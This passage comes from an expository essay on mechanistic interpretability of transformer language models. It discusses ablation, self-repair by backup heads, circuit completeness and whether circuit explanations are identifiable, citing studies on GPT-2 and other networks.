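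Neither result of the experiment would settle whether the name movers are parts of the mechanism. Training might remove the behaviour by changing only the S-inhibition heads, so that the name movers copy the wrong name. The name movers would then keep their copying ability even though they had been parts of the mechanism. Or training might damage copying throughout the network, including in heads that had nothing to do with this behaviour. The experiment needs at least a control network that gets the same amount of training on something else.

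Retraining also changes the behaviour only by changing the components' weights, so Baumgartner and Gebharter's objection to interventions on wholes applies to it. The top-down half of the 2021 revision requires only a change to the input.

This kind of top-down test is simple to run on a transformer. We change the text so that the behaviour should start or stop, and record what the component does. If we replace the second "John" with a third name, there is no repeated name to avoid, so the S-inhibition heads should stop sending their signal about "John". The weights do not change, so we are observing the same components throughout.

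The four conditions of the revised account correspond to familiar experiments. Ablating a head on the original text tests whether inhibiting its activity stops the model's output. Patching the head's output from the original text into a run on the altered text tests whether stimulating that activity produces the model's output. Recording the head on both texts shows whether its activity occurs when the input does. To meet the matching condition, the patched head output should fall within the range that the head produces on ordinary texts. Running these experiments on the same pairs of texts, with the altered text as a control, deals with Baumgartner and Casini's counterexample.

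Passing all four would be good evidence that the head belongs to the mechanism, but it would still leave the activity unnamed.

### What each result permits one to conclude

| Result | Weak causal standard: it makes a difference | Strong causal standard: it carries a variable | Part-and-activity standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation lowers the score, but mean and resample ablation do not | It matters compared with writing nothing | Its variation on these texts has no demonstrated role | It may supply something constant; its activity is unknown |
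| Resample ablation lowers the score | What it writes on one text rather than another matters | It may carry a relevant variable; an exact prediction of each swap's effect must still be tested | It is a candidate part; its activity is unknown |
| Ablating it has no effect | No difference found with this replacement while the rest is intact | Not ruled out | Not ruled out, since other components may compensate |
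| The circuit is faithful | Together, its components are enough under this ablation | Nothing about variables inside the circuit | It contains candidate parts, with no activities assigned |
| The circuit is also complete and minimal | Each component matters in some setting, and nothing important seems to be missing | Still nothing about variables | Better grounds for saying which components belong |
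| Two circuits show a double dissociation | Each matters more for its own task | Nothing about what either carries | Neither is just a bottleneck for both tasks; they may still do the same thing |
| The behaviour stops when the text changes, and the component's output changes with it | Not shown without an intervention on the component | The output carries information about the change | With the other three conditions, evidence that it is a part |
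| Reversing the names changes the effect of ablation as one description predicts | It matters for both orders | Evidence against variables that predict otherwise | Evidence for that description over its rival, though not over every other |

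## What if other components compensate for an ablated one?

When an ablation leaves the behaviour unchanged, the component may be irrelevant, or other components may have compensated for its loss. Wang and colleagues found such compensation in GPT-2 small. They ablated all three name movers at once to check that they had found every head that copies "Mary" into the prediction, and were surprised that Mary's lead over John fell by only 5%.

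They then searched the ablated network for heads that now affected the logits directly, and called the eight strongest "backup name movers". Before the ablation, four of these heads closely resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subject of the clause.

### The Hydra effect

This kind of compensation within a single forward pass is called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found it in a very different network, a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family language model. The paper measured each layer's importance in two ways on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the network's top answer. The total effect is how much resample ablation of the layer changes that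 logit.

For most layers and prompts, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

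They also found a second kind of compensation. Late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the leading answer, and they lowered it less when an attention layer no longer promoted that answer. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two kinds together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from the MLP layers rather than from backup heads.

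Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads, and from factual prompts to ordinary training text. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

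Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in networks of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much from token to token that no single percentage describes it. On some tokens, the network predicted the correct token more strongly after the ablation than before it.

### Proposed causes of self-repair

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair in GPT-2 came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random units so that a network learns not to depend on any one of them. But the Chinchilla network also repaired itself and was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself might occasionally break components, which would reward robustness in the same way.

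Some self-repair needs no backup at all. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the final stream by a factor proportional to its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. If the factor is $S$ before the ablation and $S'$ after it, and no later component reacts, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

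Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling could account for about 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. They trace another part to small sets of MLP neurons that normally cancel what earlier components write and have less to cancel after an ablation. These neurons differ from prompt to prompt.

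A more speculative explanation is the iterative inference hypothesis that each layer refines the current prediction. If later layers correct whatever error remains, removing an earlier contribution would leave more error for them to correct, and self-repair would be a side effect of the network's normal operation.

Recent evidence makes it more plausible that compensation is a normal process. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of successive layers during ordinary runs on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tended to produce an output that partly opposed the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity between the two outputs was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. The pattern was absent early in training and emerged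 later.

Patrawala and colleagues also intervened on the earlier layer's contribution and found that the correction grew roughly in proportion to it. Ablating a layer would therefore understate how much that layer contributes. If a layer adds 1 to a logit and the next layer subtracts 0.2 in response, ablating the first layer also removes the correction, so the logit falls by only 0.8. This pattern can't explain the backup name movers, though, because GPT-2 is one of the two model families that don't show it.

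### Two components and a score of 4

A simple example shows how much single ablations can mislead. Components A and B together produce a score of 4, and the score is 0 without them. Either component alone might produce the full 4 (OR), both might be required for any score (AND), or each might contribute 2 (additive).

| Arrangement | Score without A | Score without B | Score without both | Total credit from single ablations |
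|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% + 0% = 0% |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% + 100% = 200% |
| Additive | 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% + 50% = 100% |

The two components together produce the whole score in every row, but single ablations divide the credit between them correctly only in the additive arrangement. The OR arrangement is the dangerous one for circuit research because an investigator who tests components one at a time would discard both.

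Restoring components one at a time gives the opposite errors. If we remove both components and then restore one, the score rises to 4 in the OR arrangement, stays at 0 in the AND arrangement and rises to 2 in the additive one. The total credit is then 200%, 0% and 100%, respectively.

Real components usually fall between these cases. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating the three name movers and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The ratio would be 1 if the effects added up, and it would have no upper limit if the heads were perfect substitutes.

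### Causes that counterfactual tests miss

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces these errors to the theory of causation behind most interpretability experiments. On David Lewis's counterfactual account, one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. The account has trouble with overdetermination, where an effect has several causes, each sufficient on its own. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment and shatter it, the bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown. The shattering therefore depends on neither throw, although it would be odd to say that neither broke the bottle.

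Preemption is a related case, in which one cause prevents another from acting. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, hers shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if she had not thrown. Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption.

If a backup compensates fully for the main cause, ablating the main cause doesn't change the output, so single ablations would miss it. Mueller is therefore too optimistic in thinking that preemption is easier to handle because an investigator could find the main cause with single ablations, then ablate it to reveal the backup. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by finding the name movers with path patching, which keeps backups from compensating.

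A separate problem is that causal dependence isn't always transitive. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. The same can happen in a network. Suppose component A raises component B by 1, and B raises the score by 1, but A also directly lowers the score by 1. Ablating A leaves the score unchanged, even though B depends on A and the score depends on B.

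If B depends on A and the output depends on B, then the output depends on A as long as every route from A to the output passes through B and A can bring about every value of B. Routes rarely all pass through a single head, because the residual stream provides ways around it. Mueller therefore recommends reading each arrow in a circuit diagram as a claim only about the two nodes it connects.

Because of this, a circuit search that keeps only components with a noticeable effect on the output will miss some that explain how an intermediate result arises. Keeping every local influence instead will produce an unreadable diagram. Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, where an existing circuit for continuing numbered lists included a learned feature that promotes the next item, but no connections leading into it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activity as the outcome instead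 of the network's prediction. In the new circuit, early features detected particular numbers, later ones detected sequences of numbers, and still later ones detected increasing sequences.

Mueller argues that these puzzles about all-or-nothing causes still apply to neural networks, even though effects there come in degrees, because researchers usually set a threshold that decides whether a component is in the circuit or not. Mueller concedes, however, that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components have the same effect, their contributions often add up, so each one remains detectable.

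### Searching in both directions

Since removing and restoring make opposite errors, one remedy is to do both. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, divide circuits into AND, OR and ADDER gates, where an ADDER gate is the additive arrangement. Each gate consists of one receiving component and the connections that lead into it. Their procedure has three steps:

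1. Run the network on the original text and replace each connection's signal with one from an altered text. Keep the connections that matter. This finds complete AND and ADDER gates, but at most part of an OR gate.
2. Run the network on the altered text and restore each connection's original signal. Again keep those that matter. This finds complete OR and ADDER gates, but at most part of an AND gate.
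3. Compare the results. Connections found only by replacing belong to AND gates, those found only by restoring belong to OR gates, and those found both ways belong to ADDER gates.

To check this classification, Chen and colleagues removed one or two connections at a time from the gates they had found in GPT-2 small. In the AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. In the OR gates, removing one did little damage. In the ADDER gates, removing two did considerably more damage than removing one.

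Chen and colleagues then added the second direction to three existing search methods and tested them on tasks involving indirect objects, later years and grammatical agreement, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. The new circuits were about as faithful as ordinary ones of the same size, but removing them damaged the network more. Chen and colleagues measure completeness by this damage, which is simpler to check than Wang and colleagues' criterion.

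The gates also have some bearing on activities. When Chen and colleagues labelled the heads with the roles Wang and colleagues had given them, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same role, and AND gates typically joined heads with different roles. One would expect this if the heads in an OR gate are interchangeable because they do the same job. But the roles come from the earlier research and can't be identified from the gates alone.

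The classification also depends on how many connections each search keeps. If the first search keeps many more than the second, some ADDER connections will look like parts of AND gates. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping the same number of connections in both searches, but this assumes that the two searches are comparable when those numbers are equal.

### Removing the main heads first

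Gong and colleagues ask which heads become more important once the main heads are gone. Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures each candidate head twice:

1. Ablate the candidate in the intact network and record how much the output changes.
2. Ablate the main heads, then ablate the candidate as well, and record how much *further* the output changes.
3. Subtract the first result from the second, and rank the candidates by the difference.

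In the example with a score of 4, suppose A is the main component. In the OR arrangement, removing B changes the score by 0 when A is present and by 4 when A is gone, a difference of 4. In the additive arrangement, the change is 2 both times, so the difference is 0. In the AND arrangement, the change shrinks from 4 to 0. (The actual method measures changes in the network's whole output distribution instead of one score.)

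Gong and colleagues prove that something like the second measurement is needed to distinguish a perfectly idle backup from an irrelevant component. The two can have the same activity, the same single-ablation effect and the same gradient (the output's sensitivity to small changes in the component), so any score based only on these facts about the intact network must rank them equally.

Gong and colleagues tested whether conditional co-ablation could pick out the eight known backups for the name movers among 141 heads. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head. The score was 0.60 for single ablation, 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact network, and 0.94 for conditional co-ablation. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did as much damage as the name movers, the score dropped to 0.40,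 so the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads and not to damage in general.

A ranking doesn't show that the heads compensate for the ablated ones, so Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and froze the method's eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs to prevent them from compensating. Mary's lead fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they froze eight random heads instead. Losing the name movers also affected the full network and a circuit without backups differently, with a gap of 0.47. Adding the eight heads to that circuit reduced the gap to 0.24.

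A cruder method narrowed the gap even more, to 0.18, by choosing heads with large effects in the damaged network. Removing those heads disturbed predictions on unrelated text about three times as much, which suggests that many of them were generally important rather than specific backups. So a good completeness score is not enough to show that a circuit contains the right heads.

The evidence from other behaviours is weaker. In 11 of 12 tests covering four kinds of head, higher-ranked candidates tended to compensate more, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12. In all eight of the other networks, adding the heads chosen by the method worked better than adding random heads, but in only five did it work better than adding the network's next-strongest induction heads. The method also needs someone to supply the main heads, which single ablations may have missed.

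### Holding the backups still

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues try to avoid that requirement in *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026). They borrow an idea from the theory of actual causality, which asks what caused a particular outcome. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and only Suzy's hits it, we can show that her throw broke the bottle by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit it and then removing her throw. The bottle then survives. The equivalent in a network is to patch one group of heads while holding later components at their normal values.

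In GPT-2 small, pinning components reverses the ranking of the name movers and the backups. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched each group without pinning anything, the name movers had an effect of 0.14 on Mary's lead and the backups had an effect of 0.74. When they averaged over different choices of components to pin, the name movers' effect rose to 1.16 and the backups' fell to 0.60.

Testing every combination of heads is impossible in a large network, so a search method called JuntaLearner samples them instead. It gives every head a score and repeatedly draws sets of heads, favouring those with high scores. It patches each set and raises the scores of heads that increase the damage. The sets start large, so that a main head and its backup are likely to be patched together, and shrink as the search goes on.

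Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared it with patching single heads on five tasks in each of three networks. Besides faithfulness, they measured how much removing the circuit damages performance on its own task, and how far that damage exceeds the average damage to other tasks. All three measures give extra weight to small circuits, and higher scores are better.

| Method | Damage to own task | Faithfulness | Damage beyond that to other tasks |
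|---|---|---|---|
| Patching single heads | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| JuntaLearner, same settings for every task | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

With the same settings for every task, JuntaLearner's advantage is tiny. Its clearest benefit is speed on the largest network, Llama-3.1-8B, where it took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching single heads. It was slower than patching single heads on the two smaller networks.

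Pinning every eligible component lowered all three measures in GPT-2 and Llama, even though pinning ranked the name movers above their backups. This may be because the evaluation lets backups react freely. Pinning helps identify which heads produce the behaviour in the intact network, but someone who wants to disable the behaviour needs to remove the backups too.

### Does a backup belong to the mechanism?

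The weak causal standard excludes a completely idle backup from the circuit because the backup makes no difference while the main heads are intact. But if the backup would fully compensate for losing the main heads, they make no difference either, so the standard also excludes the components that copy the name. A defender can reply that the two groups make a difference *together*, but this includes the idle backup in the circuit along with the main heads. The standard can distinguish them only by also holding fixed what each component does in the intact network, as pinning does.

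Compensation can also make an explanation fail the strong causal standard. Suppose the name movers carry the variable "name to output", and we transplant their outputs from a text where the answer is "Anna". According to the algorithm, the model should now output "Anna". If the backups restore "Mary", the explanation fails the test, even though the name movers determine the answer in a normal run. Mapping the variable to both groups together might pass the test, but the mapping would no longer show which group normally does the copying.

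The part-and-activity standard raises the different question of whether an activity that a component performs only after damage belongs to the normal mechanism. McGrath and colleagues ask much the same question about whether to hold the original layer or the layers that compensate for its loss responsible for the output.

The argument for including backups is that they improve prediction, which is Craver's reason for valuing mechanistic explanations. An explanation that lists only the name movers wrongly predicts that ablating them will eliminate Mary's lead. Gong and colleagues conclude that a causal explanation of a self-repairing network must describe how responsibility shifts when its main circuit fails. People also include backups when describing other systems, as an engineer normally would with a hospital's emergency generator.

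The case against including backup components is that they don't explain the model's normal output, just as a backup generator doesn't explain why the lights are on when the mains power is working. Craver, Glennan and Povich require a component's activity to lie causally between the input and the output, and an idle backup has no activity. Their example of the two kidneys doesn't support including it either, because both kidneys normally filter blood. McGrath and colleagues add that networks never meet this sort of ablation in ordinary use, so robustness to it may be useless there. Including everything that compensates would also mean including the final rescaling step, which would offset the loss of almost any head.

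These arguments concern two different phenomena, GPT-2 small's prediction of "Mary" and its continued prediction of "Mary" after its name movers are ablated. A backup component that contributes nothing until the ablation belongs only to the mechanism for the second. Leaving it out should not by itself make a circuit explanation of the first incomplete, unless the explanation also claims to predict the effects of ablation.

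The known backups, however, contribute even in the intact network. Gong and colleagues found that they added 0.57 to Mary's lead of 2.57 before the name movers were removed, and 1.68 afterward. They are therefore arguably minor parts of the normal mechanism, whatever one's view of idle components.

A mechanist would still have to say what the backup heads do, because "takes over" is a filler term, like "encodes". The backups contributed more, step by step, as Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers, so a single rule might cover both the intact and the damaged network. For example, the backups might copy "Mary" more strongly the less other heads have already written it. One could test that rule by leaving the name movers in place, adding or subtracting the direction for "Mary" in the stream that the backups read, and recording how much they copy.

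## Can several circuits pass the same tests?

If several groups of heads can do the same job, different searches may find different circuits, and each circuit may pass every test. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data, together with the assumptions of the analysis, allow only one value for it. Knowing that two numbers add up to 7, for instance, doesn't identify them, because they could be 3 and 4 or 2 and 5. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one circuit explanation can pass the usual tests.

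Two different explanations can both be right. For example, a physiologist can explain a heartbeat in terms of muscles or ion channels. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they concern the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but differ on which algorithm the network runs or which parts run it.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

To count explanations, Méloux and colleagues needed networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It is an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tried two strategies that researchers also use on large networks:

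1. *Where, then what.* Find a circuit, then interpret it. They removed everything outside each possible circuit and kept the circuits that made no errors. They then gave each neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and accepted the result if every neuron's gate followed from the gates of the neurons feeding into it.
2. *What, then where.* Choose an algorithm, then locate it. They tried matching each intermediate step to different groups of neurons, and kept the matches with an interchange accuracy of 100%.

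Neither strategy led to a single explanation.

| What might be unique | Result in the XOR network |
|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 circuits make no errors |
| The interpretation of a circuit | 535.8 per circuit on average, 45,543 in all |
| The algorithm | Both of the algorithms tested fit perfectly |
| The location of an algorithm | 159 perfect matches for the two algorithms together |

The first row may overstate the problem, since two of the 85 circuits may differ by only one unimportant connection. The second row is more surprising, because even a fixed circuit has hundreds of readings.

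A small invented network shows how this can happen. Its first layer has two neurons, $u = x_1 - x_2 + 1$ and $w = x_2 - x_1 + 1$. Its second layer also has two neurons, $c = \max(0, (u-w)/2)$ and $d = \max(0, (w-u)/2)$, and the output is $c + d$.

| Input | $u$ | $w$ | $c$ | $d$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
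| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To read $u$ as a logic gate, we have to decide whether its middle value, 1, counts as "on". If it doesn't, $u$ computes "$x_1$ and not $x_2$". If it does, $u$ computes "$x_1$ or not $x_2$". We can treat $w$ the same way. Under both readings, $c$ is on exactly when $u$ is on and $w$ is off, $d$ is on exactly when $w$ is on and $u$ is off, and the output is right for all four inputs. Both readings therefore pass the test, even though they give $u$ different gates.

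As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of working circuits, though only up to four gates. This gives some hope that language networks, which have to use the same components for many tasks, will also have fewer. But a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

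### Two circuits with few connections in common

Nobody can list every circuit in a transformer, but researchers can look for pairs that differ. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a small subgraph that completes the sentences about Mary and John, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two subgraphs had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both. Each produced the right name every time, even with all other connections set to zero.

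Further searches produced 20 good subgraphs, and the set of connections they all shared shrank as more were found. One subgraph needed only three connections, and none was indispensable, because the search could find another good subgraph without it.

Chen and colleagues argue that backup heads can't explain these results, since backups take over only after an ablation, whereas these subgraphs coexist in the normal network. Their evidence that the subgraphs coexist is weak. Each subgraph performs the task only after the researchers switch off about 96% of the network, which never happens in ordinary use. The search also selects connections that help produce the right answer, so it could assemble a route that the intact network hardly uses. A subgraph with three connections can include at most six components, far fewer than the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

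One of their own measurements is also evidence against two independent mechanisms. Removing the first subgraph leaves 93% of the second one's connections in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about what guessing between the two names would give. Either the second subgraph depends heavily on the 96 shared connections, or the rest of the network interferes with it. The experiment still shows that a subgraph can be small, accurate and damaging to remove without being the only such subgraph.

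### One copying mechanism, many circuits

Two circuits can also differ because the search is unreliable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this on a copying task. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five words again, and the network should then produce the target. The researchers drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training text and added a mixed control condition. They ran an automatic search three times per condition in each of five Pythia networks (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), which gave 75 circuits.

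In the largest network, two circuits from the same word-frequency band shared 38.5% of their combined connections on average, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. Word frequency therefore changed the circuits only slightly, much less than repeating the search did. Only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three searches on the same band. The circuits still worked equally well on one another's test prompts.

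If the connections found in only one band served a mechanism specific to words of that frequency, they should help mainly with those words. The researchers added each band's unique connections to the core that all five conditions shared. In the largest network, this raised accuracy by 0.76 on the same band and by 0.73 on the others. In all but the smallest network, the connections that appeared in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the core lacked. Swapping internal states between bands also changed the answer as expected at least 94% of the time in these networks.

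These tests can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. The researchers trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and to look up a memorised answer after another. They selected six networks in which ablation had confirmed that the two rules used different components. In these networks, the special connections for one rule did not help with the other.

The evaluation method can hide how much circuits differ. A common method keeps all outgoing connections from any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. A stricter method keeps only the connections that the search selected. The looser method puts back many of the connections the search left out, so it can make an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect. In the largest network, it increased the shared core's accuracy by 85 percentage points.

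The paper distinguishes three possible reasons for finding several circuits: the search may be noisy, several minimal subgraphs may be equally good, or the network may contain several independent pathways. The results directly support the first two. They are compatible with the third but don't establish it.

### One circuit, several mechanisms

A search can also make the opposite mistake and combine different mechanisms in one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrated this by deliberately mixing two tasks. One was addition. The other was entity binding, in which the network reads "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to say what box D contains. They measured the faithfulness of circuits in Llama-3.1-8B:

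| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit scores highly enough to look like a single mechanism, but 15% of its connections come only from the addition circuit and 55% only from the entity-binding circuit. A high score therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains just one mechanism.

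Someone who thinks of a dataset as one task could make this mistake unknowingly. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for instance by adding a third person to the sentences about Mary and John. In each of three networks (GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), they found a circuit for every variant the network could do and tested whether that circuit also worked on related variants.

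| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence for different mechanisms within one task. The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret because one variant's mechanism may include the other's, or the search may have missed some connections that both variants need. In the Pythia copying experiments, circuits from rarer words also worked better on common words than circuits from common words did on rarer ones (92% against 72% in the largest network), probably because the rare-word circuits were bigger. Rai and colleagues compared circuits of equal size, which rules out that explanation, but keeping the top 5% of connections may still capture one variant more completely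 than another.

The two studies agree where they overlap, although one finds a single mechanism behind many circuits and the other finds several mechanisms behind one task. On repeated sequences, all nine of Rai and colleagues' pairs transferred in both directions, just as the copying circuits did. The studies also changed their prompts in different ways. Replacing a common word with a rare one leaves the required computation unchanged, but adding a person or asking about a different box may change it.

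They also agree that shared connections are a poor guide to shared mechanisms. In Rai and colleagues' experiments, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs of circuits that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, and 0.45 for pairs in which neither circuit transferred.

Rai and colleagues suggest sorting prompts by the connections that matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. This separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, but the new circuits clearly divided the variants between them in only four, compared with two when the researchers grouped the prompts at random. For the other pairs, sorting was not consistently better than random grouping.

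### When are two interpretations the same?

To count mechanisms, we need to know when two descriptions refer to the same one. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. This lets them compare two networks without first working out what either does.

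Their method alters components outside a network's known circuit to make a variant that should have the same interpretation. It then checks whether the variant's internal states are closer to those of the original or the second network being compared. If the original is closer half the time, the two networks are indistinguishable and score 1. If the original is always closer, they score 0, and if it is closer 70% of the time, they score 0.6.

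Sun and Toneva first tested the method on 600 transformers that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built these from six known programs, four that sort the list and two that count. Pairs of different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average, while sorting and counting programs scored 0.01 against each other. On the task of identifying indirect objects, GPT-2 and Pythia networks scored 0.13 against each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. But networks in one family also share training data, which could make their internal states similar even if they use different algorithms. The reliability of the variants also depends on the reliability of the circuits used to make them.

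The theory assumes that the networks' outputs are close, that a small change in a circuit causes only a small change in the internal states, and that those states contain enough information to compare the circuits. Under these assumptions, networks with very different internal states can't have nearly equivalent interpretations, so a large difference in states is evidence against a shared interpretation. Similar states are weaker evidence for one, especially if the interpretations are vague. An interpretation as vague as "compute the right answer in one step" fits every network that does the task, just as an unrestricted map can match a network to any correct algorithm. Whether two networks "do the same thing" therefore depends on how detailed the description is.

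### What a finite number of experiments can establish

The available experiments may not be able to confirm even a precise claim. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) work out when an experiment can certify a claim, meaning that the chance of asserting it falsely stays below a chosen level $\alpha$. They assume the experimenter has specified the possible mechanisms and how likely each is to produce a given result.

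The answer depends on $D^*$, the average information that one trial gives for distinguishing the real mechanism from the closest one that would make the claim false. If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials is enough. Otherwise, a procedure that is sure to certify the claim needs on average at least

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $D^* = 0.01$, that is about 300.

He and colleagues describe two small networks, one with loops and one without, that produce the same outputs at a chosen moment. An experimenter who observes only the input and that output can't tell them apart, however many trials they run. If the experimenter can also record one internal unit, about 17 trials give odds of 20 to 1 for one network over the other. This supports the realist's hope that new kinds of evidence can settle a question when more of the same evidence can't.

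They also examined GPT-2 small and five networks with the same design, trained from different random starting points. They replaced the outputs of sets of heads at the last token with outputs from a prompt that had a different answer, and counted the patch as a success if the network then preferred that answer. The smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the others, although all six networks got 98.9–99.8% of the sentences right.

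In each of the five retrained networks, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passed, so a narrow question can have a unique answer even in a language network. But this answer only identifies which heads carry the name at the last token, not how the network selects that name. And with a threshold of 95%, some of the networks need three heads.

On seven larger networks, with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 claims of the form "at most this many heads are enough". One successful set proves such a claim. Calling a circuit "the smallest" is a much stronger claim than calling it small, because it requires showing that no smaller set works. Ruling out every head on its own took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out every pair took 100,000 to 300,000.

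### Pragmatists and realists

A pragmatist may not mind that several explanations pass. On this view, which Méloux and colleagues trace to Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein, an explanation is good if it serves its purpose, which here is to predict and control the network. If two circuits do this equally well, a researcher can use either. Physicists similarly use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

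A realist about parts would object that the network has one set of connections and does one thing with them, so if two incompatible accounts pass, the tests were too weak. The comparison with mechanics doesn't fully answer this objection. The two versions of mechanics give the same predictions for every experiment, whereas two circuits usually imply different results if a particular connection is cut, and a researcher can test that by cutting it.

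Pragmatists and realists would judge a dispute over swapping subspaces differently. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that such a swap can activate a normally dormant pathway, and that the resulting explanation then misdescribes how the network works. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that people can still use the explanation to predict and manipulate the network. A pragmatist can accept this reply, but a realist can't, because the pathway may play no part in normal runs.

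A realist needs a way to choose between explanations, and preferring the smallest circuit isn't enough. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an otherwise different explanation, and in their experiments, choosing by size didn't narrow the options to one. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all the network's states and to include a causal reason for leaving out each component it omits.

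### Do activities narrow the choice?

Requiring an activity for every part can increase the number of explanations that pass. When Méloux and colleagues assigned a logic gate to each neuron in the XOR network, their 85 circuits yielded 45,543 interpretations. Each gate was a claim about what a neuron does, but the test could not rule out most of the alternatives.

Describing activities helps when researchers test the descriptions by intervening on the network. In the invented XOR network, suppose we set $u$ to 1 and $w$ to 0, a combination that no input produces. If 1 counts as "off" for $u$, both neurons are off and the output should be 0. If 1 counts as "on", the output should be 1. The network outputs 0.5, so both readings are wrong. The description "$u$ subtracts the second input from the first and adds 1", together with the rules for the later neurons, predicts 0.5.

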